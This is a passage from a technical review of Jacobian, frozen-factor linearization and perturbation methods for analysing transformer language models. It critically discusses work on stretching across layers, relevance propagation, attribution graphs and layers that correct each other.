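Aubry and colleagues explain the exponential growth of token vectors with depth by assuming that the layers share their singular vectors and that input and output directions coincide. Every block's Jacobian is then about U S Uᵀ, and the stack behaves like one matrix I + A applied repeatedly, which would supply the repeated map that fixed-point analysis relies on. Fernando and Guitchounts's measurements conflict with the second assumption. With the skip connection removed, they found self-alignment below 0.20 throughout Llama, but the assumption requires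 a value near 1. They used isolated tokens and averaged matrices, which could account for some of the gap.

A second difficulty with the argument is that Aubry and colleagues write the next state as (I + J_l) x(l), omitting the constant term of the Taylor expansion. This equation holds for a small change in the state, but generally not for the state itself. They present the repeated map as an interpretation and test two of its consequences, straight paths and exponential growth. Most trained models showed exponential growth. The straightness score, which is 1 for a perfectly straight path, averaged 4.25 in trained models and 6.54 in untrained ones, so training made the paths straighter, but they were still far from straight.

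The coupling score also correlates with performance. For each model, Aubry and colleagues averaged coupling over all pairs of layers and over prompts from six benchmarks, then compared it with the model's score on a public leaderboard that uses those benchmarks. Coupling explained 80% of the variance between models, more than parameter count, depth or vector width. As two Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters were trained, their coupling and accuracy increased roughly together. In small image classifiers, coupling explained 93% of the variance in test accuracy across training checkpoints.

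This is a correlation, and better training could raise both quantities. Several of the models also come from the same families, and some are fine-tuned versions of others, so they are not independent data points. No experiment in the paper changes a language model's coupling to test whether its performance also changes.

### Stretching over the course of training

Farid treated each block of Pythia-70M (six layers) and Pythia-160M (twelve layers) as a map on the residual stream of all 16 tokens in a context jointly. He estimated the largest singular value of each block's Jacobian for eight prompts, at eleven checkpoints of Pythia-70M and six of Pythia-160M.

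For each layer he reported the logarithm of that singular value minus the logarithm of the factor by which the residual stream grew. The subtraction matters because a perturbation that doubles while the state also doubles has not grown relative to the state. Before training, this exponent fell from about 1.2 in the first layer to 0.53 in the last layer of Pythia-70M and 0.39 in the last layer of Pythia-160M. Averaged over layers, it started at 0.75 in the smaller model and 0.59 in the larger one. Training raised these averages to 2.32 and 2.17, and neither had levelled off by the last checkpoint.

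The whole stack changed much less. Its finite-time Lyapunov exponent, the logarithmic stretching per layer, rose from 0.87 to about 1.1 in Pythia-70M, where it settled within the first 3% of training, and from 0.45 to 0.58 in Pythia-160M. Over twelve layers, 0.58 per layer amounts to a thousandfold stretch. The stretch factor would have been in the tens of trillions if each layer's output had lined up perfectly with the direction the next layer stretches most.

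Farid divides the logarithm of the actual stretch by the logarithm of this upper limit and calls the ratio coherence. Coherence fell from 0.67 to 0.36 in the smaller model and from 0.52 to 0.22 in the larger one. He concludes that the expanding directions of consecutive layers become less aligned during training.

If every layer doubles every vector, coherence is exactly 1, although no direction is special. Coherence can therefore also fall because layers start to stretch a few directions much more than the rest, even if the directions stretched by different layers were unrelated from the start. The OLMo measurements favour this explanation, since the overlap between adjacent layers was exactly at chance before training and slightly above it afterwards. But they come from a different model and from isolated tokens. Measuring the overlap in Pythia would settle the matter.

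### Which part of the block amplifies

A block's Jacobian combines several operations that affect perturbations differently. Jaca and colleagues separated these operations in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, and got qualitatively the same results in the larger Phi-4-mini-instruct.

The largest singular value of the feed-forward part was above 1 at every layer, so it could amplify some perturbations. On average, it also increased the squared length of a perturbation in a random direction, except in the first few layers. Both effects were strongest toward the end of the model.

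For attention, Jaca and colleagues used the whole sequence. If A is the matrix of attention weights, X the token vectors and W the fixed matrix that attention applies to them, a small change dX produces

dY = (dA) X W + A (dX) W

The first term appears because changing the vectors also changes which tokens the model attends to. The second term mixes the changed vectors with the old weights. The first term is zero if each token attends to only one token, but the measured weights were far from that. It is also zero in the single-token design of Fernando and Guitchounts, where the attention weight A is always 1 and so dA is always zero.

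Attention's largest singular value was above 1 at every layer and grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. Jaca and colleagues attribute all amplification that depends on the current state to the first term, and argue that mixing cannot stretch a perturbation beyond what W allows. That limit holds for the change at any one token, but they measure the combined length over all tokens, which can exceed it. If 16 tokens all attend fully to the same earlier token, a change of length 1 there reappears 16 times, with a combined length of 4. Copying alone can therefore make the singular value grow with the square root of the number of tokens.

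Normalization counteracts this growth. Its Jacobian is

(1/s)(I − x xᵀ/|x|²)

where s is the root-mean-square size of the entries of x. It removes the part of a perturbation that points along x and divides the rest by s. If earlier layers have made the state ten times larger, the next block therefore sees a perturbation one tenth the size. The skip connection carries the original perturbation past this step, so the removed part remains in the residual stream.

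In a smaller measurement on GPT-2, Vo and Tong's *Analyzing Spectral Information of Transformers* computed separate Jacobians for attention and the feed-forward part at the last token. The largest singular values were high in the first and last layers and typically between 15 and 45 in the layers between. The paper also reports that attention concentrates its effect in fewer directions, but it measures this by dividing the second singular value by the first. A higher ratio means less concentration, so the higher ratios it found for attention suggest that attention's effect is less concentrated.

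Jaca and colleagues tested the linear approximation with finite perturbations. They shifted a single token slightly and followed the change through the layers, where it grew quickly, levelled off and then shrank near the end. Where it levelled off, its size was proportional to the size of the initial shift raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007. A product of Jacobians predicts an exponent of 1, since doubling the initial shift should double the resulting change. For the smallest shifts, rounding error in the 16-bit arithmetic broke this proportionality. The exponent describes only the size of the change, so this result does not show whether the Jacobians also predict its direction.

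### Spectra and particular computations

In the sentiment networks, the eigenvectors of the slowest mode explained a computation well enough to predict how a word such as "excellent" would change the output.

The measurements in transformers do not yet support statements of that kind. Fernando and Guitchounts counted the dominant directions of the composed map but did not identify what they represent. A matrix with an effective rank of 6.7 has few enough leading directions to examine one by one, as Maheswaranathan and colleagues did with the slowest mode of their networks. The result would be more convincing if the matrix came from full prompts.

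They came closest to studying function when they compared the Jacobians with groups of related coordinates. At each layer, they linked every coordinate of the residual stream to the 20 whose values correlated with it most strongly across the 1,000 texts, then used a clustering algorithm to divide the coordinates into groups. Coordinates with links to several groups were amplified more than those with links inside one group in 16 of Llama's 32 layers. In OLMo, the number of such layers rose from none before training to 14 and then 24. In Gemma, coordinates with links to several groups were amplified less in 13 of 42 layers and more in four. The typical difference was 0.13 standard deviations in Llama and 0.25 in trained OLMo. The comparison relates sensitivity to how the activations are organized, but it does not connect either of them to a word, a fact or a step in an answer.

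The eigenvectors of a single transformer block are also harder to interpret than the LSTM's, because the next block has different eigenvectors. If the first block only scales a direction, the next block generally mixes it with others. The singular vectors of the full product avoid this problem, but they describe only the whole pass, not the steps in between.

Farid lists two tests that would bring these spectra closer to an explanation. The first is whether coherence predicts how robust a model is to perturbations or how well researchers can edit what it has learned. The second is whether a linear operator fitted to the path through the layers can predict the effect of an intervention several layers later, and whether its eigenfunctions match known features.

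## Exact linear rewritings of a single forward pass

Unlike the true Jacobian, the detached Jacobian gives a model's output when multiplied by the input. To compute it, researchers run the model on a prompt, record certain intermediate values, and hold them constant. The rest of the computation is then linear in the prompt's token vectors.

### Three factors to hold constant

In many open-weight language models, every nonlinear step has the form A(x)x, where the matrix A(x) depends on the input x. If we hold A at A(x\*), its value on a prompt x\*, the step becomes multiplication by a fixed matrix.

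| Step | As the model computes it | With the factor held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | x / s(x) | x / s(x\*) |
| Attention, output at token j | Σ_i a_ij(x) W x_i | Σ_i a_ij(x\*) W x_i |
| Swish activation | u · sigmoid(u) | u · sigmoid(u\*) |
| SwiGLU, a gated feed-forward layer | Swish(Vx) ⊗ Zx | Swish(Vx\*) ⊗ Zx |

Here s is the root-mean-square size of the vector's entries, a_ij is the weight that token j gives to token i, and ⊗ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. W, V and Z are weight matrices, which are the same for every prompt.

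A product of fixed matrices is a fixed matrix, and the skip connection only adds the identity. The whole forward pass therefore becomes

y = Σ_i J⁺_i x_i

where x_i is the vector with which token i enters the model and y is the vector from which the model predicts the next token. The matrix J⁺_i, the detached Jacobian for token i, depends on the whole prompt but multiplies only x_i.

Neural network software can compute these matrices automatically. Its "detach" operation leaves a number unchanged but treats it as a constant during differentiation. Detaching the three kinds of factor doesn't change the model's output, and the software's ordinary Jacobian routine then returns J⁺.

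The method requires layers without constant terms. If each block only adds a constant vector, as in the earlier example of two stacks with identical Jacobians, every J⁺ is the identity and the sum omits those vectors.

Normalization is the clearest case in which the true Jacobian can't reproduce the output. Doubling x also doubles the divisor s(x), so the output stays the same, and multiplying the true Jacobian by x gives zero. For x = (3, 4), the normalized vector is (0.85, 1.13). Multiplying the frozen matrix, which holds s(x) constant, by x gives exactly that vector, while the true Jacobian gives (0, 0).

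### Golden's reconstructions

Golden applied this method to models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Mistral and OLMo 2 families, up to a compressed 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3. He extended an observation by Mohan and colleagues about image-denoising networks with ReLU activations and no constant terms. A ReLU gate is either 0 or 1 and stays constant under small changes in the input, so in those networks multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the input already reproduces the output.

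The relative error of the reconstruction was about 10⁻³ in 16-bit and 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic. In the journal version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025), it was below 10⁻¹³ in 64-bit arithmetic. The error is rounding error, since it shrinks as precision increases. The equation for y holds by algebra, so the small error confirms that the code froze the right factors, but it isn't evidence that the model behaves linearly.

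Golden measured the stable rank of each matrix J⁺_i for 100 short phrases. Stable rank is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest of them. The average for the first token was 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B. He concludes that a few singular vectors are enough to approximate the whole forward computation.

The stable rank doesn't establish that conclusion, and a low effective rank doesn't limit how many input directions affect the output y. A direction with a small singular value can still contribute a lot to y if the input has a large component along it.

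Golden also translated the singular vectors into words by finding the tokens whose vectors were closest to them or the tokens that the model's output matrix scored highest. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The leading output directions of its matrices corresponded to candidates for the next word, such as "most" and "first", and the leading input directions corresponded to words in the prompt, such as "bridge" and "Marin".

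He repeated this for the matrices that map the prompt to each intermediate layer. In Qwen 3 14B, the leading output directions of the layer 28 matrix for the token "bridge" corresponded to "bridge" and then to "highway" and "coast". The directions for the token "out" corresponded to "highway" and "exit". The directions in early layers did not correspond to intelligible words.

### A chord instead of a tangent

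The frozen map differs from a Taylor linearization, though the two are easy to confuse. The first title of Golden's paper called the models "locally linear", while the journal version uses "pointwise linear". For the Swish function f(x) = x · sigmoid(x) at x = 1, the gate sigmoid(x) is 0.731, so the frozen slope is 0.731. The derivative is 0.928 because it also includes 0.197 from the gate increasing with x.

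| Input | Swish | Frozen map from x = 1 | Tangent line at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.197 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 1.25 | 0.972 | 0.914 | 0.963 |
| 1.5 | 1.226 | 1.097 | 1.195 |

The tangent line is much more accurate than the frozen map close to 1. When the distance from 1 halves, from 0.5 to 0.25, the tangent line's error falls from 0.031 to 0.009, while the frozen map's error falls only from about 0.13 to 0.06. The frozen map is a chord of the curve through the origin and (1, 0.731), so it is also exact at 0, where the tangent line is wrong.

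For a general step y = A(x)x, a small change dx produces

dy = A dx + (dA) x

The frozen map keeps the first term and drops the second. The two terms are usually of similar size, so the second is not negligible however small the neighbourhood. For attention, the dropped term is the change in attention weights. Jaca and colleagues attributed all state-dependent amplification to this change.

Golden acknowledges that J⁺ is accurate only at the prompt where he computed it and would be very different a short distance away. He argues that this matters less for language models because their inputs are always token vectors from a fixed list, never points in between. This defence works for the model's inputs but not for its inner layers, where activations vary continuously and researchers deliberately change them.

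### Many matrices pass the same test

It is easy to find a matrix that reproduces one output from one input. For any input x and output y, the matrix

M = y xᵀ / |x|²

gives Mx = y, and it contains no information about how the model got from x to y. For several tokens, the matrices M_i = y x_iᵀ / Σ_j |x_j|² also add up to the right output. For an eight-token prompt in Llama 3.2 3B, the matrices have about 75 million entries in total, and exact reconstruction imposes only 3,072 equations on them.

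These trivial matrices would also produce several of Golden's findings. Each has a stable rank of exactly 1. Its output direction is y, which the output matrix turns into the model's most likely next words, and its input direction is x_i, which corresponds to a word of the prompt. They would not produce the later singular vectors or the differences between tokens, such as "exit" appearing for "out" but not at the top for "bridge".

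A steering experiment has a similar weakness. Golden computed J⁺ at an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", multiplied it by the token vectors of another prompt and mixed the result into that prompt's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. He reports one such pilot example for each of three models and takes them as validation that J⁺ captures meaning. But multiplying the trivial matrix by the new prompt's token vectors gives a multiple of the steering phrase's activation, and adding such a vector is a standard way to steer a model. A comparison with this simpler method would show whether J⁺ adds anything.

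The best defence of J⁺ is that every factor in it is either one of the model's weight matrices or a scale, gate or attention weight that the model used on that prompt. Unlike M, J⁺ can be split by layer, attention head or token into pieces that each correspond to part of the computation in the forward pass.

This defence narrows the choice of matrix but still allows more than one. Suppose a unit multiplies two inputs, 2 and 3. If we freeze the first, the linear map has slopes (0, 2) and credits the whole output of 6 to the second input. If we freeze the second, the slopes are (3, 0) and the first input gets all the credit. Averaging the two maps gives (1.5, 1), which credits 3 to each input. All three maps return 6 and use only the model's own numbers. The true gradient is (3, 2), which gives 12 when applied to the same inputs.

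SwiGLU multiplies two branches in this way, and attention multiplies weights by token vectors. Golden froze the Swish branch and the attention weights, so his matrices attribute each product entirely to the other factor.

### Relevance propagation

Researchers who explain individual predictions had reached the same step by another route. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score that a model gives to its prediction and passes it back through the layers, dividing it among the inputs of each layer. Its main requirement is conservation, which means that the shares must add up to the score. In the notation above, if c is the vector that turns y into the score, the share of token i is

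R_i = cᵀ J⁺_i x_i

and the shares add up to cᵀy because the J⁺_i x_i add up to y. One backward pass gives the shares of all tokens, so LRP doesn't need the full matrices.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) showed in *XAI for Transformers* that the ordinary gradient does not conserve relevance in attention and normalization. If a normalization layer adds a small constant ε to the variance before taking the square root, the share of relevance that survives the layer is ε / (ε + variance). With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, that is about one millionth. Ali and colleagues therefore detached the attention weights and the normalization scale. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (2024) points out that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) had already linearized small attention-only models in the same way.

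*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) gives the usual rule for activation functions, which is to pass a unit's share through unchanged. For Swish, this is the same as freezing the gate.

Ali and colleagues tested the shares by replacing every word of a text with a placeholder and restoring the words in order of relevance. If the order is good, the model's probability for the correct class rises quickly. The table gives the area under the curve of this probability for film reviews (IMDB), single sentences from reviews (SST-2) and tweets classified by emotion.

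| Method | IMDB | SST-2 | Tweet emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.516 |
| Ordinary gradient times input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.652 |
| Attention weights frozen | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.675 |
| Normalization frozen | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.735 |
| Both frozen | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.750 |

Freezing both the attention weights and the normalization gave the best result on all nine datasets in the study, but most of the gain came from freezing the normalization. Freezing only the attention weights lowered the score slightly on IMDB.

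*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) keeps the frozen normalization but not the frozen attention. It derives the frozen normalization from a Taylor expansion around zero instead of around the input. It divides the credit for a product equally between the factors, as in the (1.5, 1) map above, and passes the attention weights' half back through the softmax that computes them.

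The two approaches were compared by replacing tokens in order of relevance, once from most to least relevant and once in reverse, and measuring the area between the two curves of the model's confidence. For questions about a passage, they were also compared on how often the most relevant token was inside the correct answer.

| Test | Gradient times input | Attention frozen | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
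| LLaMA 2 7B, next word on Wikipedia (area) | 0.18 | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| LLaMA 2 7B, film reviews (area) | 0.12 | 1.72 | 2.50 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, answer found | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Flan-T5-XL, answer found | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

Achtibat and colleagues attribute the large gap in Mixtral to its extra nonlinear steps, including softmax functions in its expert layers and nonlinear weighting in its feed-forward layers. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of freezing attention. It does show that two methods that both conserve the score can disagree about which tokens mattered, and that one can predict the effect of removing tokens much better than the other. Achtibat and colleagues also acknowledge that replacing tokens can create inputs unlike any in the model's training data.

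Frozen factors can also help predict the effects of interventions inside a model. In activation patching, a researcher replaces one activation with its value from another prompt and reruns the model. Attribution patching estimates the result from the gradient, without the rerun. *RelP* (2025) uses LRP's coefficients instead of the gradient. It was tested on eight models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2 7B, using 100 prompts in which the model must work out who receives something. Its estimates were closer than attribution patching's to the results of real patching, particularly for the residual stream and feed-forward outputs. Patching can move an activation a long way, and a chord can then be a better approximation than the tangent line. In the Swish example, the chord did better at an input of 0, although the tangent line did better near the base point.

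### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used frozen factors to trace how Anthropic's models produce an answer step by step. They replaced the feed-forward layers with a trained substitute, a cross-layer transcoder, instead of freezing those layers' gates. The transcoder has up to 30 million units called features, of which only about a hundred are active at each token. Many features respond to a recognizable idea, such as a particular city.

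When the substitute replaced the feed-forward layers of an 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original's on half of a set of test prompts. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the substitute's error back at every layer as a constant and freeze the attention weights and normalization scales. The result reproduces the model's activations and output exactly because the corrections, like the offsets c_l in the deviation equation, were computed from the path itself.

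They then draw a graph whose nodes are active features, input tokens, error terms and possible outputs. The edge from feature s to feature t has weight

(activation of s) × (frozen slope from s to t)

and the input to each feature is the sum of its incoming edges, apart from constant bias terms. Ameisen and colleagues give this as their reason for freezing, because it makes the contribution of one feature to another well defined.

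The frozen slope is a sum over paths. At each layer, information either stays at its token along the skip connection or moves to another token through an attention head, which multiplies it by the frozen attention weight and the head's weight matrix. Each term of the sum is a route through particular heads, which is the most detailed form of the claim that J⁺ is made of the model's parts. With 12 heads and a skip connection per layer, a path across three layers has 13³ = 2,197 possible combinations of steps, even if we ignore which tokens it visits.

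The model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph for this prompt has three main paths, which run from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for their first letters to the output.

Ameisen and colleagues tested such graphs in two ways. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature and measured the effect on later features, which had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graph. They also applied the same perturbations to the exact copy and the original model. One layer later, the cosine between the two responses was about 0.8 and the normalized squared error about 0.4, and the gap widened considerably over further layers. The second test froze attention in the original model too, so it doesn't measure any error from freezing attention.

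### What frozen attention leaves out

Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which frozen attention made their graphs "essentially useless". One is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't explain why the model attended to that word, which depends on the "Aunt" before it.

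The same problem arose with a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but not to the fact that the option beside it was 1945.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention scores in terms of features. Before the softmax, the score that determines how much one token attends to another is a product of the two tokens' vectors, with a weight matrix between them. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each token. When the model predicted "Sally", the important pairs matched a search for any name, and for the name of an aunt or uncle, with features of that kind on the word "Sally". When the researchers suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features within the relevant heads, the model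 predicted generic aunts' names instead. For the question about the war, the heads relied on features that mark an answer as correct, and moving those features to another option changed the model's choice.

To keep the number of attention paths manageable, they used residual-stream features at every layer instead of transcoder features, so the attributions through the feed-forward layers are no longer linear. They warn that these attributions may be uninterpretable or hold only very close to the prompt. The pairs also explain only a score before the softmax, not how the softmax turns the scores of competing tokens into weights.

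Two other papers address the same gap. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* presents a method for finding the signals that make a head attend to a token, using a single forward pass and no replacement model. *Revisiting LRP* reports that existing LRP methods for transformers ignore positional encoding (the information about word order), which breaks conservation.

### The four jobs

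The frozen map divides the output y itself into contributions from the tokens, layers and heads of one forward pass, which neither the true Jacobian nor the deviation equation can do. Fixed points allowed a similar decomposition in the sentiment networks, because the state's position on the line was the sum of the words' contributions.

However, the frozen map is a worse local approximation than an ordinary linearization. Sussillo and Barak's test requires the linear term to dominate the terms left out. If the input to a normalization layer grows by 1%, the output doesn't change, but the frozen map predicts growth of 1%. The error is as large as the prediction, however small the change.

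The frozen matrices also differ from layer to layer and from prompt to prompt. Because there is no single update that the network repeats, their eigenvalues can't be read as memory lengths.

Each prompt needs its own set of matrices, so covering many inputs with few maps is also difficult. Golden suggests computing the matrices for many predictions in a dataset and looking for patterns. Averaging them over texts would give a frozen-factor version of the Jacobian lens. Attribution graphs go further, because they use the same features and transcoder weights for every prompt. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's arithmetic, for example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" feed into features for numbers that end in 5. But Ameisen and colleagues found most of these general connections hard to interpret, partly because connections between tokens also depend on attention, which varies with the prompt.

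Methods based on frozen factors do best at predicting the effects of interventions. LRP rankings predict which tokens a model's output depends on, and the graphs predict which features influence others a few layers later. Some of these successes are weaker evidence than they seem, though. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a direct edge is almost certain to pass a steering test when attention is frozen, because the test then repeats the linear calculation that produced the edge. The more informative test is whether changing one feature has the predicted effect two or more steps further along the graph.

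## Perturbation tests of how far a linearization holds

A Jacobian is exact only for infinitely small changes, so its usefulness for larger ones has to be measured. The two properties that matter are range, which is how far an input can change before its Jacobian stops predicting the effect well, and agreement, which is how similar the Jacobians at different inputs are.

Two functions from earlier examples show that agreement between derivatives at different points doesn't imply that each linearization holds over a wide range, or the reverse. The function x + 0.1 sin(50x) has slope 6 at every multiple of 2π/50, so derivatives sampled at those points agree perfectly, but at a distance of 0.03 the linearly predicted change is already 39% too large. The linearization of |x| at 2 holds over a wide range, but the derivatives at 2 and −2 have opposite signs.

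### Adding a vector at one site

Range is the simpler property to test. In *Transformer Field Theory*, Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez (2026) added a vector εu, with direction u and size set by ε, to the residual stream of GPT-2-style models at one layer and one token, and measured the change δy in the gap between two next-token scores. Their main prompt lists capital cities and ends with "The capital of Spain is", and the two scores are those of "Madrid" and "London".

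If the linear approximation holds, δy is ε times a constant slope s, which they estimated from small values of ε. They define nonlinearity as

η(ε) = |δy(ε) − εs| / |εs|

so η = 0.2 means that the measured effect differs from the predicted one by a fifth. If the network squared its input, a change of ε around the base point 3 would have the effect 6ε + ε². Then η would be ε/6 and would reach 0.2 at ε = 1.2.

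A second test checks whether the effects of two vectors add up. They can fail to add up even when each vector alone has a linear effect. Suppose a unit multiplies its two inputs, 2 and 3. Raising the first by 1 adds 3 to the output, and raising the second by 1 adds 2, but raising both adds 6 instead of 5. The error relative to the sum of the separate effects is again 0.2.

At layer 7 and the last token, both errors stayed below 0.20 over the range of ε that Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez plotted, except at very small values of ε, where dividing by a number close to zero inflates the error. The 0.20 line is only a visual reference, and ε measures absolute length, so the same range would not carry over to a model with longer or shorter activations. The result also depends on the site. Across many sites, the gradient predicted the measured effects well overall, but some sites responded in a strongly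 nonlinear way.

Another experiment tested whether the change a perturbation causes at an intermediate layer is enough to reproduce its effect on later layers. The change was recorded and added to a clean run at the same layer, and the later layers were compared. If the recorded change is the full measured one, this test can't fail, because the clean state plus the change is exactly the perturbed state. It tests linearity only if the change is the first-order response, as a note in the procedure suggests. The reported error grows at large amplitudes, which fits the first-order interpretation.

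Their largest perturbations came from pairs of prompts such as "The capital of Spain is" and "The capital of France is". They took the difference between the two activations at the last token after layer 10 of GPT-2 Small and added multiples of it to the Spain run. Adding the full difference turns the Spain activation into the France activation. Across 20 country pairs, the gradient from the original run still predicted the change in scores well. However, GPT-2 Small's 12 layers are numbered from 0, so only one layer remained between the change and the output.

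### Directions that barely affect the output

The effect of a perturbation depends on its direction as well as its size. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, measured how changes to a hidden state alter the model's whole next-token distribution. They used the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. To second order, a small change d to the state produces a divergence of

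½ dᵀK d, with K = JᵀFJ

Here J is the Jacobian from the hidden state to the next-token scores, and F = diag(p) − ppᵀ depends only on the predicted probabilities p. The first-order term vanishes because the divergence reaches its minimum, zero, when the two distributions are equal.

For two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, raising the first token's score by 0.5 gives a predicted divergence of 0.0113, compared with an exact value of 0.0099.

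In trained language models, this formula predicted the divergence well at moderate perturbation sizes, where the effect was large enough to measure. Unlike the divergence, the prediction loss has a first-order term, because it compares the model's distribution with the actual next token. A linear prediction of the change in loss was almost as accurate as one that included the quadratic term.

Mudarisov and colleagues then found that perturbations along the directions with the largest eigenvalues of K changed the output by orders of magnitude more than perturbations of equal length along the remaining directions. This held at almost every layer, and the gap usually widened toward the end of the model. A random perturbation in thousands of dimensions lies mostly in the less sensitive directions, so in a test that uses random vectors, the linearization of the output can appear valid over a wide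 range mainly because the output barely changes.

When a change is too large for one Jacobian, a researcher can split it into steps and compute a new Jacobian at the start of each. For the squaring function, moving the input from 3 to 4 changes the output by 7. One linearization at 3 predicts a change of 6, while two half-steps, linearized at 3 and 3.5, predict 6.5. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to steer models, which means changing their activations to alter their output. The method searches for the change that shifts a target feature, such as verb tense, while disturbing other predictions least, and it measures the disturbance with the same matrix K.

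Replacing K with the identity matrix, which treats all directions as equally sensitive, increased the disturbance by a median factor of 1.3 in GPT-2 Small, 1.8 in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 in Qwen3-8B. The Jacobian therefore helps in choosing a direction, though Wang and colleagues kept it fixed across steps for the two larger models to save computation.

### Stable regions and recovery

An output can also stay almost constant across a wide region of activations and then change abruptly at the region's boundary. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) reported such regions in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. The regions appear during training and become sharper in larger models, and similar prompts tend to fall into the same region.

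The function tanh(20(x − 1)) has the same shape. Its slope at 0 is practically zero, so a linearization there predicts no change at any distance. The output has changed by only 0.0007 at x = 0.8, but by almost 2 at x = 1.2. The Jacobian is accurate throughout the flat part but does not show where that part ends. Sussillo and Barak's search could find the saddles between memories, whereas a Jacobian at one prompt's activation describes only the region around that activation.

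In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts made much larger changes to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded activations from 1,000 texts and found the plane that captured the most variance across layers. They then ran the model on the prompt "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." and replaced the activation at one layer with a point from a grid in that plane.

After jumps at layers 7, 15 and 23, the state moved back toward its original path within the plane. After jumps at layer 0, it often ended far away, and jumps at layer 31 produced even larger deviations. Few steps remain after layer 31, so the state would have little chance to recover. Fernando and Guitchounts describe the recovery as attractor-like and suggest that the network may correct its own errors.

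The test is weak evidence for an attractor. Each replacement activation kept only two coordinates and set all the others to their average, so even a jump to the original point in the plane would have erased most of the prompt's information at that position. The measurements also tracked the path only within the plane, so they would miss a perturbation that grew in any of the other 4,094 dimensions. Fernando and Guitchounts caution that such jumps may not reflect how the model responds to subtler changes.

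### Layers that undo the previous layer's work

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found correction in ordinary forward passes and used Jacobians to explain it. The study computed the cosine between the vectors that each pair of layers adds to the residual stream, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. If layers only added new information, the cosines would be zero or positive. For adjacent layers, the average was about −0.2 in five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2). Layers further apart had cosines near zero or above. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show the pattern.

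If two contributions have the same length, a cosine of −0.2 means that the second cancels a fifth of the first. This cosine is small but very unlikely to arise by chance. When Patrawala and colleagues paired contributions from different tokens, the cosines averaged −0.004 with a standard deviation of 0.033, so −0.2 is about six standard deviations below that average.

Training produces the pattern. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through, visible by 21%, and stronger after that. It also varies between tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, a line break averaged 12.4 adjacent pairs with a cosine below −0.1, while the token "sustainability" averaged 7.6. Numbers, dates and punctuation also had high counts, and the count rose by about one for every 1,000 tokens of preceding text. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that correction is strongest where a token's meaning depends on its context.

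A negative cosine alone does not prove that the later layer reacts to the earlier one, since both could be responding to something else. An experiment tested this by adding α times the earlier layer's contribution, a, to the next layer's input, so that α = −1 removes the contribution and α = 1 doubles it. As α increased, the next layer opposed a more strongly, and the cosine changed almost linearly. With the contribution removed, the cosine became positive, most strongly in earlier layers, so the next layer partly replaced what was missing. The later layer therefore responds directly to the earlier one's contribution.

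This is the deviation equation over one layer, and its Jacobian shows which parts of a the next layer removes. Let A be the Jacobian of the next layer's contribution, without the skip connection. A small change d to the input changes the contribution by Ad, and the layer counteracts d if the inner product dᵀAd is negative. This number stays the same if we replace A with its symmetric part

S = (A + Aᵀ)/2

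The eigenvectors of S are orthogonal, so dᵀSd = Σ λ_i q_i², where q_i is the component of d along the ith eigenvector and λ_i is its eigenvalue. The layer counteracts perturbations along eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues and reinforces those along eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues.

Patrawala and colleagues split a into these components and collected the eigenvalues for its 50 largest, in 50 cases with correction and 50 without. The eigenvalues had a single peak at 0 without correction, and peaks near −1 and 0.5 with it. Once the skip connection is included, an eigenvalue of −1 means the block removes the component completely, and 0.5 means it makes the component one and a half times as large. The next layer therefore erases some parts of the earlier contribution and strengthens others, instead of shrinking all of it by the same factor.

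Among the studies covered so far, this is the clearest case of using a transformer Jacobian to identify a mechanism. It succeeds partly because the eigenvalues only have to describe one layer's effect on its input vector, not what happens over many layers.

There are three reasons for caution about the details. First, S describes only the part of the response that lies along d. For example, the matrix with rows (−1, −3) and (3, −1) has S = −I, which looks like complete removal in every direction. But it maps (1, 0) to (−1, 3), so the layer erases the original vector and writes one three times as long in a perpendicular direction. A layer that only copies from one direction to another would also give S both positive and negative eigenvalues, in matching pairs. Copying alone can't explain the result, because about 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues are negative.

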